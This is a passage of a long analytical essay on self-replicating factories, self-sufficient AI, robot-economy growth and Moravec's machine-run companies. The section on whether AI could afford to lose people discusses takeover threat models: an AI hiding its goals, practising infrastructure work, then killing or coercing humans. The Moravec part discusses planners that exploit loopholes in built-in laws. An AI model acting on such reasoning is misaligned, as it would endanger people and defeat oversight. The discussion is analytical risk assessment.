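| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

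The total is compatible with a 100-ton seed, but the ranges are so wide that the upper figure for fabrication is more than a hundred times the lower one. The team had also chosen 100 tons and one year as trial values before checking them against its estimates, so it assumed the copying time rather than deriving it.

The study's appendix on fabrication, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes the seed has about a million parts of a thousand different kinds. One casting robot would make the moulds for all of them, which gives it about 30 seconds per part. To prove that the factory could make every part, the team would have needed a complete list, which it thought would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. The team argued instead that most machines consist of the same few basic types of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses, and that the factory could make each type.

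This argument is reasonable for bolts but weaker for parts that have to be extremely precise. The team itself thought ball bearings might have to come from Earth.

### Matter, energy and information

Closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, has so far meant mainly parts and materials. NASA distinguished three kinds:

- **Matter closure:** the factory can obtain every material and make every part.
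- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy.
- **Information closure:** it can control the whole process.

Energy looks like the easiest of the three, because the factory would extend its solar roof as it grew. But the Moon has two weeks of darkness after every two weeks of sunlight, which is presumably why the team's growth forecasts allow two calendar years for each year of work.

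Information closure is the part of the plan that involves human engineers. The team wanted a factory that could run itself, but also considered having people on Earth supervise it or operate it by remote control. The team also expected people to design the improvements to later factories. Machines would produce their successors while people designed them, which is almost the reverse of what is happening at AI companies.

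The team thought the factory's computing needs could be met. It estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, which now fit on a memory card. But finding out why a furnace has cracked is much harder than storing its description. The four tons of mobile repair robots would have to do the kind of maintenance that chip factories still leave to technicians.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference, cited progress in Japan as evidence that it was credible. A government-backed study had forecast factories capable of "self-reproduction", and FANUC was about to open a factory where robots would make robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. More than forty years later, FANUC still has people assembling spindles.

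Robert Freitas returned to the subject in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), written with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. They argue that full closure must be possible because systems with full closure already exist. Their examples are computer viruses for information, which copy themselves without help, and the factories of the United States for matter, which together can make more factories.

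The virus is a poor comparison, since copying a file takes far less information than running a mine and a foundry. American industry is a better one, but it depends on people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a manufacturing system copies itself if it makes all its own equipment, whoever controls it. American industry meets that definition, but it doesn't show that machines could do this without people. It also shows only that a very large system can achieve matter closure. NASA acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

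Size is such a problem because adding a machine to make one missing part tends to create a need for other parts. If the factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a grinding machine, whose own parts it may not be able to make. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part. If the machines needed to make them add 500 new kinds, the machines for those add 250, and so on, the list will end at about 2,000. But if every 1,000 new kinds require another 1,000, the list will grow until it includes every kind of part in the economy.

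### The last few per cent

The team could calculate matter closure more exactly for raw materials than for parts, because Apollo astronauts had brought back soil to analyse. For each element, the calculation is:

soil per kilogram of factory = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × fraction extracted)

The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 6.8% aluminium, and the team assumed the factory would extract 93% of it. If half the factory's mass is aluminium, each kilogram of factory requires about 8 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so if just 1% of the factory is copper, each kilogram of factory requires about 750 kilograms of soil. The same soil can go through every extraction step, so the scarcest element determines how much the robots have to dig.

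The best way to reduce digging is to design machines without scarce elements. The team's own design used only 18 elements and required 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. With the mixture of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would have required almost 3,000. Either mixture required no more than 14 kilograms for 90% closure. Because the last few per cent required so much more soil, the team suggested that importing 5 to 10% of each factory's mass from Earth might make sense.

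Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", after the few substances an animal needs from food because its body can't make them. Chips are usually listed first. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96% closure was achievable, but only looked at factories that made other products, not copies of themselves.

NASA hoped that the factory would eventually make its own electronics. The fabrication appendix allows 7 tons for chip-making equipment, but the total of 63 to 146 tons doesn't include it.

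### What a 4% gap costs

Suppose the factories achieve 96% closure, so each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of parts from Earth. If each factory builds one copy a year and 10% of the existing factories wear out in that time, the number of factories multiplies by 1.9 each year.

| Year | Factories at the start | Imports during the year | Factories at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 tons | 1.9 |
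| 5 | 13 | 52 tons | 25 |
| 10 | 323 | 1,290 tons | 613 |

The plan greatly reduces how much Earth has to ship. Over ten years, Earth sends about 2,700 tons of parts and the Moon gets 68,000 tons of factories. Freitas and Merkle quote a researcher named Friedman, who made the same point about solar cells, saying that 96% closure means shipping one twenty-fifth as much.

But the shipments have to grow as fast as the colony does. If Earth can send only 100 tons a year, the colony can build no more than 25 factories a year. It will have 117 after ten years instead of 613, and it can never have more than 250, because at that size 25 wear out every year. If the shipments stop and there are no spares, the colony will lose half its factories in less than seven years, even though it can still make 96% of what it needs.

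NASA's growth forecasts leave out wear and imports. The team calculated that a single seed could grow to produce about a million tons a year after ten years, and 4 billion tons after 18, roughly the output of all the world's industry at the time of the study. These are years of work, so ten would take 20 calendar years. The team also assumed that all the factories would work together on each new one, which brings it into use sooner and makes their number grow about 2.7-fold a year. If each factory builds its own copy instead, the number doubles each year, and output after ten years of work is 51,200 tons a year, about a twentieth of the forecast.

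Even if the faster forecast were right, producing a million tons a year at 96% closure would require importing 40,000 tons a year, or about 1,600 Apollo cargoes.

### Machines that make part of themselves

The NASA team proposed testing the idea on Earth in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also make other useful products. In the third, it would have to work from only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, from only ores and soil.

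Researchers have come closest to achieving the first phase. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds, with the help of three assembly stations. It worked from large ready-made modules, as did the crawling bars that Wyder and colleagues built more recently. The more complete the parts are, the less impressive such a result is. The NASA team gave the extreme example of a robot that reproduces just by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

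RepRap, the subject of the paper by Jones and colleagues, is a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts from plastic, while people buy the remaining parts and assemble everything. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells describes printing a set of parts and assembling them into a working copy of the printer.

Adrian Bowyer, who invented RepRap, wanted it to depend on people. He reasoned that almost every living thing depends on other species, so a machine on Earth didn't need to be self-sufficient. Clover, for example, can't reproduce without bees, and it gives them nectar in return. Similarly, RepRap would print parts accurately and tirelessly, and people would assemble them into new printers in exchange for printed goods.

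The RepRap project has estimated that its printer can make 70% of itself. It planned to raise this figure by having later versions make their own circuitry, though not their own chips. As with the potato patch, the percentage does not count labour.

The number of RepRaps grew to about 4,500 within two and a half years, faster than anything in the lunar plan. But according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners used their printers to make more printers, because a mass-produced one was much cheaper. This suggests that self-copying machines will struggle to compete wherever ordinary factories can deliver. They are better suited to the Moon, where every delivery needs a rocket.

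Jones and colleagues noted in 2011 that nobody had built a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help, as the last phase of NASA's plan requires. The makers of humanoid robots in 2026 aren't attempting it.

### Can a small colony do without chip factories?

Friedman thought chips were a bad product for a small self-copying system, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. The problem has got worse since 1980, and one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines now weighs more than NASA's entire seed. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible* adds that for full closure, a factory must make all its own components and all the tools for making them.

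Chips are so light that the colony could bring a stockpile. If each factory needs 10 kilograms of chips, the colony in the example will use about 7 tons in its first ten years, a small part of the original seed's mass. A colony of 613 factories that had stopped growing would need even less. It would replace 61 factories a year, so 100 tons of chips would last about 160 years, if they survived that long in storage.

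A stockpile is much less useful to a colony that keeps growing. The same colony would use about 4,200 tons of chips in its second decade. Doubling the stockpile would keep the colony growing for only about one more year, because the number of factories nearly doubles in that time.

Stockpiled chips would also limit the design of successors. The colony could give the next generation better arms, furnaces and software, but would still have to run them on chips designed before the last rocket left. Even if the colony's AI designed a much better chip, the colony couldn't make it. FPGAs would help, but the colony couldn't make their transistors any smaller.

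The colony might import chips at first and build a chip plant once it was large enough, because chip-making equipment produces far more than one factory needs. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine weighing several tons could make its own weight in chips in about 24 days. At that rate, a three-ton machine could supply more than 4,000 new factories a year with 10 kilograms each. Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016) reports on another NASA proposal to build up industry in space, this time with 3D printers and robots.

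But the estimate covers only one machine, and a chip plant also needs masks, pure gases, very pure silicon and spare parts, each of which takes its own equipment to make. The colony would have to be big enough to support all of this, and nobody knows whether 613 factories would be enough.

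## Could AI survive if every person died?

NASA's lunar factory would have had to build an industry out of soil. If people disappeared, AI on Earth would have a much better start because it would inherit mines, power stations and chip factories, though it would have to keep them running.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, posed this as a forecasting question in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure such that, if every person died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". She was tired of arguments about whether artificial general intelligence already existed, and wanted a milestone whose definition was harder to weaken.

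Whether AI meets the definition of self-sufficient depends on what equipment owners have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but people still do the repairs because nobody has bought the robots. If those people died, the station might shut down before the AI could build robots to replace them.

Cotra's list of what the machines would have to do is long:

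- **Power and repair:** maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips, and eventually replace all of them.
- **Mining:** dig up high-purity quartz and other raw materials.
- **Chips:** turn the quartz into wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines.
- **Construction:** build new data centres and new power sources for them.
- **Robots:** make and repair the robots that do all this.
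- **Adaptation:** find substitutes when a resource runs short, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

More efficient software would let the AIs run more copies on the same chips for a while, but Cotra expects these improvements to run out. After that, the AIs could grow only by making more hardware. In NASA's terms, they would need full closure for matter, energy and information, although they could use all of the world's industry to achieve it.

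Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects that AI could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036.

She bases this on rapid progress in AI and on how quickly she expects companies to adopt it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI can handle every step of its own production. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they can take over the work of any supplier that is slow to automate.

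Chip designers could plausibly automate on an AI company's schedule, but copper mines are less likely to. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could account for more than a tenth of the world's demand for gallium, but only about 2% of its demand for copper. A copper company that makes 98% of its sales to other customers has little reason to automate when an AI company wants it to. China also controls 80 to 90% of the refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, so an American AI company could not simply buy control of those steps.

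### Robots that work but don't spread

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks Cotra's forecast is decades too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

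Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened. Lee suspects that the robots needed more maintenance and earned less money than he had assumed. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them to replace most taxis. Lee therefore expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid that can do everything a person can and the hundred million or more that an economy would need.

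Cotra replied that self-driving cars were held back mainly by their AI, and that humanoids probably are too. If so, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Factories are already producing more of those bodies each year. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate from the growth in production if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough.

He would, but only if the robots lasted. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 16 million a year. The number of robots at work also depends on their lifespan:

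working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

Building 16 million robots a year is enough to maintain a workforce of 160 million if each robot lasts ten years, but only about 300,000 if each has to be replaced after a week because an elbow motor wears out, as in Lee's example. Repairing the elbow is better than replacing the robot, but repairs also take labor.

Lee also doubted that robot hands were good enough, since human hands have far more sensors and can hold something fragile without crushing it. Still, Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if engineers gave the world's machines bigger knobs. Binder (2026) answers the objection well in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, pointing out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Existing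 robot hands are better than that. But an amputee with a hook still has a second arm, a sense of balance and a body that heals, so durability seems the stronger of Lee's two objections.

The safety objection to humanoids would also no longer apply if every person died. The roboticist Rodney Brooks won't go within three feet of one because a powerful machine that loses its balance can hurt someone, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. Without people, a fall would only mean repairing the robot.

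### If the technicians vanished

Lee then asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. TSMC's trouble staffing its Arizona factory suggests he is right about how much this knowledge matters.

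Cotra replied that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on these jobs while the experts are still there, so the knowledge would not all be lost with them. She also said AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the jobs badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The first reply is stronger because Cotra's AIs would already have been running a chip factory, whereas the survivors in Lee's thought experiment have never worked in one. But that reply applies only to jobs that AI has already taken over or closely observed. Trial and error is a weaker answer for chips because testing a change to an early step can take three months.

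Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, many of which would be much less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate these suppliers too, much as language models learned to write essays, code and answer history questions together instead of one at a time. If she is wrong, somebody would have to automate each supplier separately, and her ten-year forecast would be very hard to defend.

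### The last one per cent

Lee was not sure whether companies would want to remove their last workers. Replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries, but it might not make the factory much faster. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand that arrangement. For most tasks, a specialized robot is already cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as someone puts the box of parts next to it.

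Cotra and Collier argued that the larger gain would come from new factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and American plants struggle to find trained staff. If machines could do the work, a company could build factories without waiting to train people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought the shortage was of experts who fix machines at night, whose work is the hardest to automate.

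Neither of them mentioned another reason to remove the last person. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that companies pay for offices, drivers' cabs, lunches and payroll systems only because they employ people. Many of these costs remain until everybody has gone. A mine with one worker underground still needs breathable air and an escape route, so replacing that worker may save far more than one salary. But this applies only where the last worker has to be there all day. A technician who visits once a month costs very little, but a factory that depends on those visits will eventually stop without them.

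### Other routes, and what to watch

Self-sufficiency might not require humanoids. Cotra thinks very intelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee did not rule this out, but thought it might take decades. He compared it to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but nobody knows how to build a bird that lands on a branch. Cotra's best argument is that living cells already copy themselves using common elements, so such machines are possible in principle. Predicting when anyone might design one is much harder, and she admitted that she could not confidently say this route was unlikely.

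Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoids there are and what they can do over the next two or three years. Lee would look especially at their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or the price. She would move her forecast later if progress in general-purpose robot control stalled. It has not stalled since then, and robots' benchmark scores rose sharply in autumn 2026.

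Cotra would count any automation of power stations, mines or chip factories as progress towards AI self-sufficiency. But Lee thinks that if specialized machines spread while humanoids remain rare, people will keep an essential role doing whatever the machines can't. Both could be right, since specialized machines might reduce the number of people AI needs from millions to thousands without reducing it to zero.

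Cotra asked about a much weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought AI might manage with people doing physical work for it a decade or more before it could manage without them, but that it would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. If a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people.

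### What counts as doing without people

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposed measuring automation by how much output would fall if people stopped working. In every major sector, she wrote, the drop would be 100%, and this has always been true. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but without people the combine harvesters would sit idle.

The claim has to specify a period of time, since a solar farm would keep producing electricity for a while with nobody around. Its output would also eventually fall to zero, because nobody would replace the parts that failed.

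Cotra estimates that removing the machines would also reduce farm yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. AI can therefore contribute a great deal to a sector that still can't run without people.

She distinguishes three milestones. The figures below are illustrative, for a sector that produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

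| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before any milestone | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy: AI can barely keep going alone | 2 | 70 |
| Parity: losing AI would hurt more than losing people | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy: people only get in the way | 105 | 10 |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, since a human partner can no longer help a computer win. Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. That point would come between parity and supremacy.

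She warns that the choice of definition can double or triple a forecast when timelines are short. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy up to one more. So if one person predicts that AI will do research without people in two years and another predicts five, they may still agree about what will happen.

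Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI. She expects research to reach supremacy first and produce AI that learns physical skills from much less data. After that, she thinks automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots. Lee's examples matter most here, because in his experience installation is the slow part.

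Adequacy could be enough for survival, though on a much smaller scale. Suppose factories make 12 million AI chips a year and each chip lasts six years, which is enough to keep 72 million running. If every person died and production fell by 99%, the factories could still support 720,000 chips, and the AI population would shrink to fit. But every essential supplier would have to reach adequacy too. If the chip factory could run at 1% of its old speed but the plant that purifies its gases could not run at all, chip production would stop when the gas ran out.

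### How fast a robot economy could grow

If robots can make robots, even a small number might soon multiply into enough to keep AI running without people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe a transition in which AI first directs human workers, and robot factories then operate without human labour. The first stage resembles Cotra's people with earpieces, but on a much larger scale and with paid workers.

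The starting workforce for robot assembly could be fairly small. Denain and Rivière estimate that building factories able to make ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Parts are a tighter limit. A humanoid's joints need reducers, precise gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into strength, and the world now makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They don't count any help from the robots.

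The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a faster start. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he thinks superintelligent AI could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories. These factories have suitable buildings and equipment, but Denain and Rivière found that converting one in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, and conversion doesn't supply the missing gearboxes.

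Binder estimated how fast the economy could grow once robots do all the work. The method uses government tables that show what about 400 American industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold:

1. Replace every worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a $30,000 robot.
2. Put all output into new machines, factories and materials instead of consumer goods.
3. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

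John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine inspired NASA's lunar factory, also worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate. If the rate is g per year, the economy doubles every (ln 2)/g years, or about 0.69/g. The rates in the table come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

| Assumption | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 14 months |
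| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with factories working around the clock | 0.79 | 11 months |

The cost of the robots hardly affects the result, because they are cheap compared with everything else. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The main limit is how quickly factories, power stations and machine tools can produce more of themselves.

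Today's economy could not start growing at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore models the transition, using energy as a rough measure of the whole economy. With machines used as they are now, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. If half of all output goes into growth, if factories work around the clock, and if new factories take six months to start producing, the two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. There would be tens of millions of robots within a few years.

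Metals would not slow this growth much. Mining is about 1% of output, and Binder calculates that even if copper, nickel and zinc mines needed two or three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar and nuclear power would avoid that limit, but at today's costs the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

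Chips may be the weakest part of the estimate. Commenters on Part 1 argued that chip factories are so complicated and slow to build that they could hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build more chip factories to make up for the delays, but acknowledged not having investigated this in detail. An input's share of spending is also a poor measure of how hard it is to replace, since a factory that needs gallium can't use more steel instead, even though gallium is a tiny expense.

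Economists disagree about the underlying theory. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed several kinds of model and found that fully automated production would dramatically raise growth in all of them. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects that in some models of explosive growth, growth eventually slows if each addition of machinery yields even slightly less than the last. This objection is strongest when machines multiply while something else, such as workers or land, stays fixed. Binder's robots remove the shortage of workers, and minerals seem plentiful enough for several doublings, so diminishing returns might come too late to prevent a huge expansion.

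The assumption of full automation is more doubtful. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that forecasts of fast progress in robotics rarely specify which problems AI would have to solve, and that progress takes more than greater intelligence. According to a forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show only what would happen if robots could do every job.

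Binder considers a case in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers could leave the other 19 to machines and concentrate on that one, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. By then, Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks. The argument works for growth if people can retrain. But an economy that is 20 times larger and still needs people for one task in 20 would stop if they died. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before AI was self-sufficient.

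### Living on what people left behind

An AI population could outlive people by a long time even if it couldn't make any of the machines it uses. A solar farm's panels can last for decades, but its inverters, which convert the current for the grid, tend to fail sooner. A robot with a warehouse of spare inverters could keep the farm running for decades. Once the spares ran out, the robot would need an inverter factory and the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply one. A gas-fired power station would stop much earlier unless machines could run the wells and pipelines.

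Chips wear out too. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the graphics chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Suppose people leave behind ten million working chips, each of which lasts six years once switched on, and the AIs can get by with a million at a time. If they store the rest and the stored chips don't deteriorate, they have enough for 60 years. But if they double the number in use every year, all ten million will be running in a little over three years, and the last will fail within ten years.

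The AIs could also scavenge. The world would be full of abandoned cars, phones and solar panels, and a capable robot could wire a chip to a panel and a few car batteries without using the grid. That is much easier than making a chip. Scavenging would give the AIs years to learn the harder skills, and they would not have to compete with anyone for parts.

The stockpile therefore has to last longer than it takes to learn to replace everything in it. If restarting the chip industry took 30 years, the AIs that economized in the example would have enough time, unlike the ones that grew. But economizing leaves fewer AIs to do the research, and other things could run out too. A 60-year supply of chips would be little use if the last working robot wore out in the eighth year.

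Cotra's definition requires AI to keep growing indefinitely, so a population that lasted 60 years on spare parts would qualify if it rebuilt the chip industry in that time, but not if it then died out. On the day people disappeared, it might be impossible to tell which would happen.

### Whether AI could afford to lose people

AI Impacts argues that killing all humans would currently be suicide for an AI, because people run the power grid and make the chips. An AI with long-term goals would want to be sure it could do these jobs before killing everyone. It could be sure only by practising them, and people are much more likely to notice an AI making its own chips than one lying about its goals.

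The argument is reassuring about a sudden attack by a careful AI, but less so about an AI that overestimates its abilities or one whose goals don't depend on surviving. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans. The practice an AI needs might also look innocent, because AI will get that practice openly if companies automate their mines, power stations and chip factories for profit.

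Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation studied how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to wipe people out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists the ability to carry on without people as one of four things AI would need to do this. It would also have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. To find the people who survived the first disaster, the AI would have to keep functioning after society collapsed.

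Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could keep people working for as long as it needed them while it built their replacements. Cotra also thinks AI could take over the world while it still depended on people for important physical jobs. That dependence would give the AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

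AI could depend on people completely and still have no reason to keep most of them. Fifty million workers, which is in the range that Cotra and Lee guessed, would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The total needed would be higher, since those workers would need their own farmers, doctors and teachers.

For this reason Cotra wants somebody to map the whole process of making and running AI, count the people it requires, and track how that number changes. As long as AI needs tens of millions of people in many countries, it would have to win over or coerce much of the world's industry, and any large group could refuse, but if it needed only a thousand people, it could find enough volunteers.

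## Robot companies that depend on human customers and voters

Moravec did not expect people to keep their jobs, but he argued in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that even companies run entirely by machines would have reason to look after people, because they would need them as customers and have to obey them as voters. He expected this arrangement to work on Earth for a long time, but not in space.

### Retirement from birth

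Hairdressers and musicians can make a living because many of their customers earn wages on farms and in factories. If robots take over the farms and factories, those wages disappear, and the robots won't replace the lost customers. Moravec wrote that in the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

Shareholders would still have money, since automation can replace a company's workers but not its owners. Moravec doubted that everyone else would put up with a small class of hereditary capitalists when they could vote to change the system. He mentioned that James Albus, who worked on automation for the US government, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries.

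Moravec's plan relied on taxing companies. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said the American pension system was going to run short of money anyway. He proposed that the government make up the shortfall with this tax, then lower the retirement age in steps as machines took more jobs, until people retired at birth.

Moravec thought most people would enjoy this. His examples were Switzerland and the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where oil money paid for health care, education and undemanding government jobs, and foreigners did much of the work. In 1999 he went further and predicted companies with no human employees or investors. People could receive such a company's profits only through taxes or whatever it chose to give away.

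### Customers, votes and built-in laws

Moravec expected ordinary goods to become too cheap to be very profitable. Tax would be a company's biggest expense, and to pay it the company would have to keep inventing things that "choosy human customers" wanted. If it failed, it would go out of business. He noted that corporations can already own property and sign contracts but have no right to life.

People would set the taxes because only people would vote. Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote and few moral problems with keeping them in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. They could fine or dissolve a disobedient company, buying force from other companies if necessary.

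Moravec's most ambitious safeguard was to write the law into the companies' motives. A company's mind would have a powerful part that made plans and predicted their results, and a much simpler part that scored those results. Suppose a company could save $50 million by dumping waste in a river. If the scoring part counted breaking the pollution law as a loss of $1 billion, the company would reject the plan even if nobody would ever find out. Moravec thought the scoring part might include the entire body of corporate law.

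He expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of these laws, which people would have to correct. This could be a bigger problem than he suggested. Programs that design robots have often found bodies that score well in a simulator but can't walk. A cleverer planner would be better at finding plans that satisfy a law's wording but defeat its purpose, and people would have to notice each loophole before they could close it.

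Moravec also wanted protection against companies that went wrong through accident or malice. "Police" clauses in the built-in law would make the other companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses would make a company split up if it grew too big.

### Exes

The same taxes would lead some companies to move their research into space. Moravec expected large, dangerous facilities on Earth to pay high taxes, and he expected competition to force companies to do ever bigger experiments. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would grow into a research division using local materials. The division would send product designs home, and the parent company would report back on what customers liked.

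If the parent company failed, the division would have no customers, taxes or voters. Moravec called such a division an Ex, short for ex-company. There would also be ex-humans, people who had become machines or enhanced themselves beyond certain limits. To do so, they would have to give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to settle in space.

An ex-company would start out with the law still built into its motives, but it would rarely meet a situation where the law applied. For example, a rule against overcharging customers would have little use on an asteroid without customers. The ex-company would also keep redesigning itself, with no voters to check that each new version kept the old rules.

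Competition could remove the rules even if most Exes wanted to keep them. Suppose half of all Exes obey a rule that slows their growth to 8% a year, while the others grow by 10%. After a century, the Exes that obey the rule would have only about 14% of the total resources. Moravec expected Exes that fell behind their neighbours to be eaten.

He was still fairly optimistic about how Exes would behave. He thought they would have a core of principles they seldom changed, and that ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law, because a reputation for decency is valuable to anyone who expects to live a very long time. But a reputation matters most among those who have something to trade. An Ex could deal honestly with every other Ex and still take no interest in people on Earth, who would have little to offer it.

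To counter this danger, Moravec proposed expanding the police clauses so that companies on Earth would defend the planet. He also predicted that machines in space would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy", in which case the defenders would fall further behind every year.

### Customers who are also voters

Moravec expected companies on Earth to build increasingly accurate models of human psychology to help them sell things, and to end up manipulating their customers with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". According to The Futurist (1999), he similarly mused in his 1999 book *Robot* that people might become like pets, or animals in a nature preserve.

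This manipulation could also affect how customers vote, though he discussed only its effect on shopping. A company that pays $6 billion a year in tax would gain $600 million a year by persuading people to vote for a 10% tax cut. The built-in law could forbid this, but somebody would have to decide where advertising ends and manipulation begins, and the companies' lawyers would be much cleverer than the people deciding.

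Voters don't have to understand a company to control it. Few airline passengers understand jet engines, but they know when a plane is late, and inspectors who do understand engines check them. Voters could likewise tell whether their pensions had arrived. They would find it much harder to detect slow damage, or a loophole that companies would not use for another twenty years. They would need expert inspectors for that, and in Moravec's world all the best experts are machines. Machines from rival companies might expose each other's tricks, which is a good reason for his antitrust clauses. But the rivals would all benefit from lower taxes, so they would have less reason to expose each other's efforts to reduce them.

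Companies could also make governments compete for them. A company with no employees doesn't need an educated population nearby, so it can move almost anywhere. For example, a country of a million people that taxes $50 billion of profits at 40% could give everyone $20,000 a year. If a neighbour of the same size attracted all the companies by charging 10%, its people would get $5,000 each, and the first country's people would get nothing.

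Moravec saw this partly as an opportunity for poor countries, which could attract industry with low taxes. He told Blair that "a little bit of human collusion" would be necessary, perhaps through something like the United Nations. More collusion than that would be needed, because every country would have to resist undercutting the others with lower taxes.

### Could machine companies trade only with one another?

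A mine could sell ore to a steelworks, the steelworks could sell steel to a robot maker, and the robot maker could sell robots to the mine. Binder's model of a robot economy works like this, with all output going into growth rather than consumer goods. So an economy can physically run, and even grow, without human customers.

In Moravec's economy, companies need customers because they need money to pay their taxes. But the customers' money comes from the companies:

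1. Companies pay $1 trillion in tax.
2. Governments give the money to people as pensions.
3. People spend it on the companies' products.
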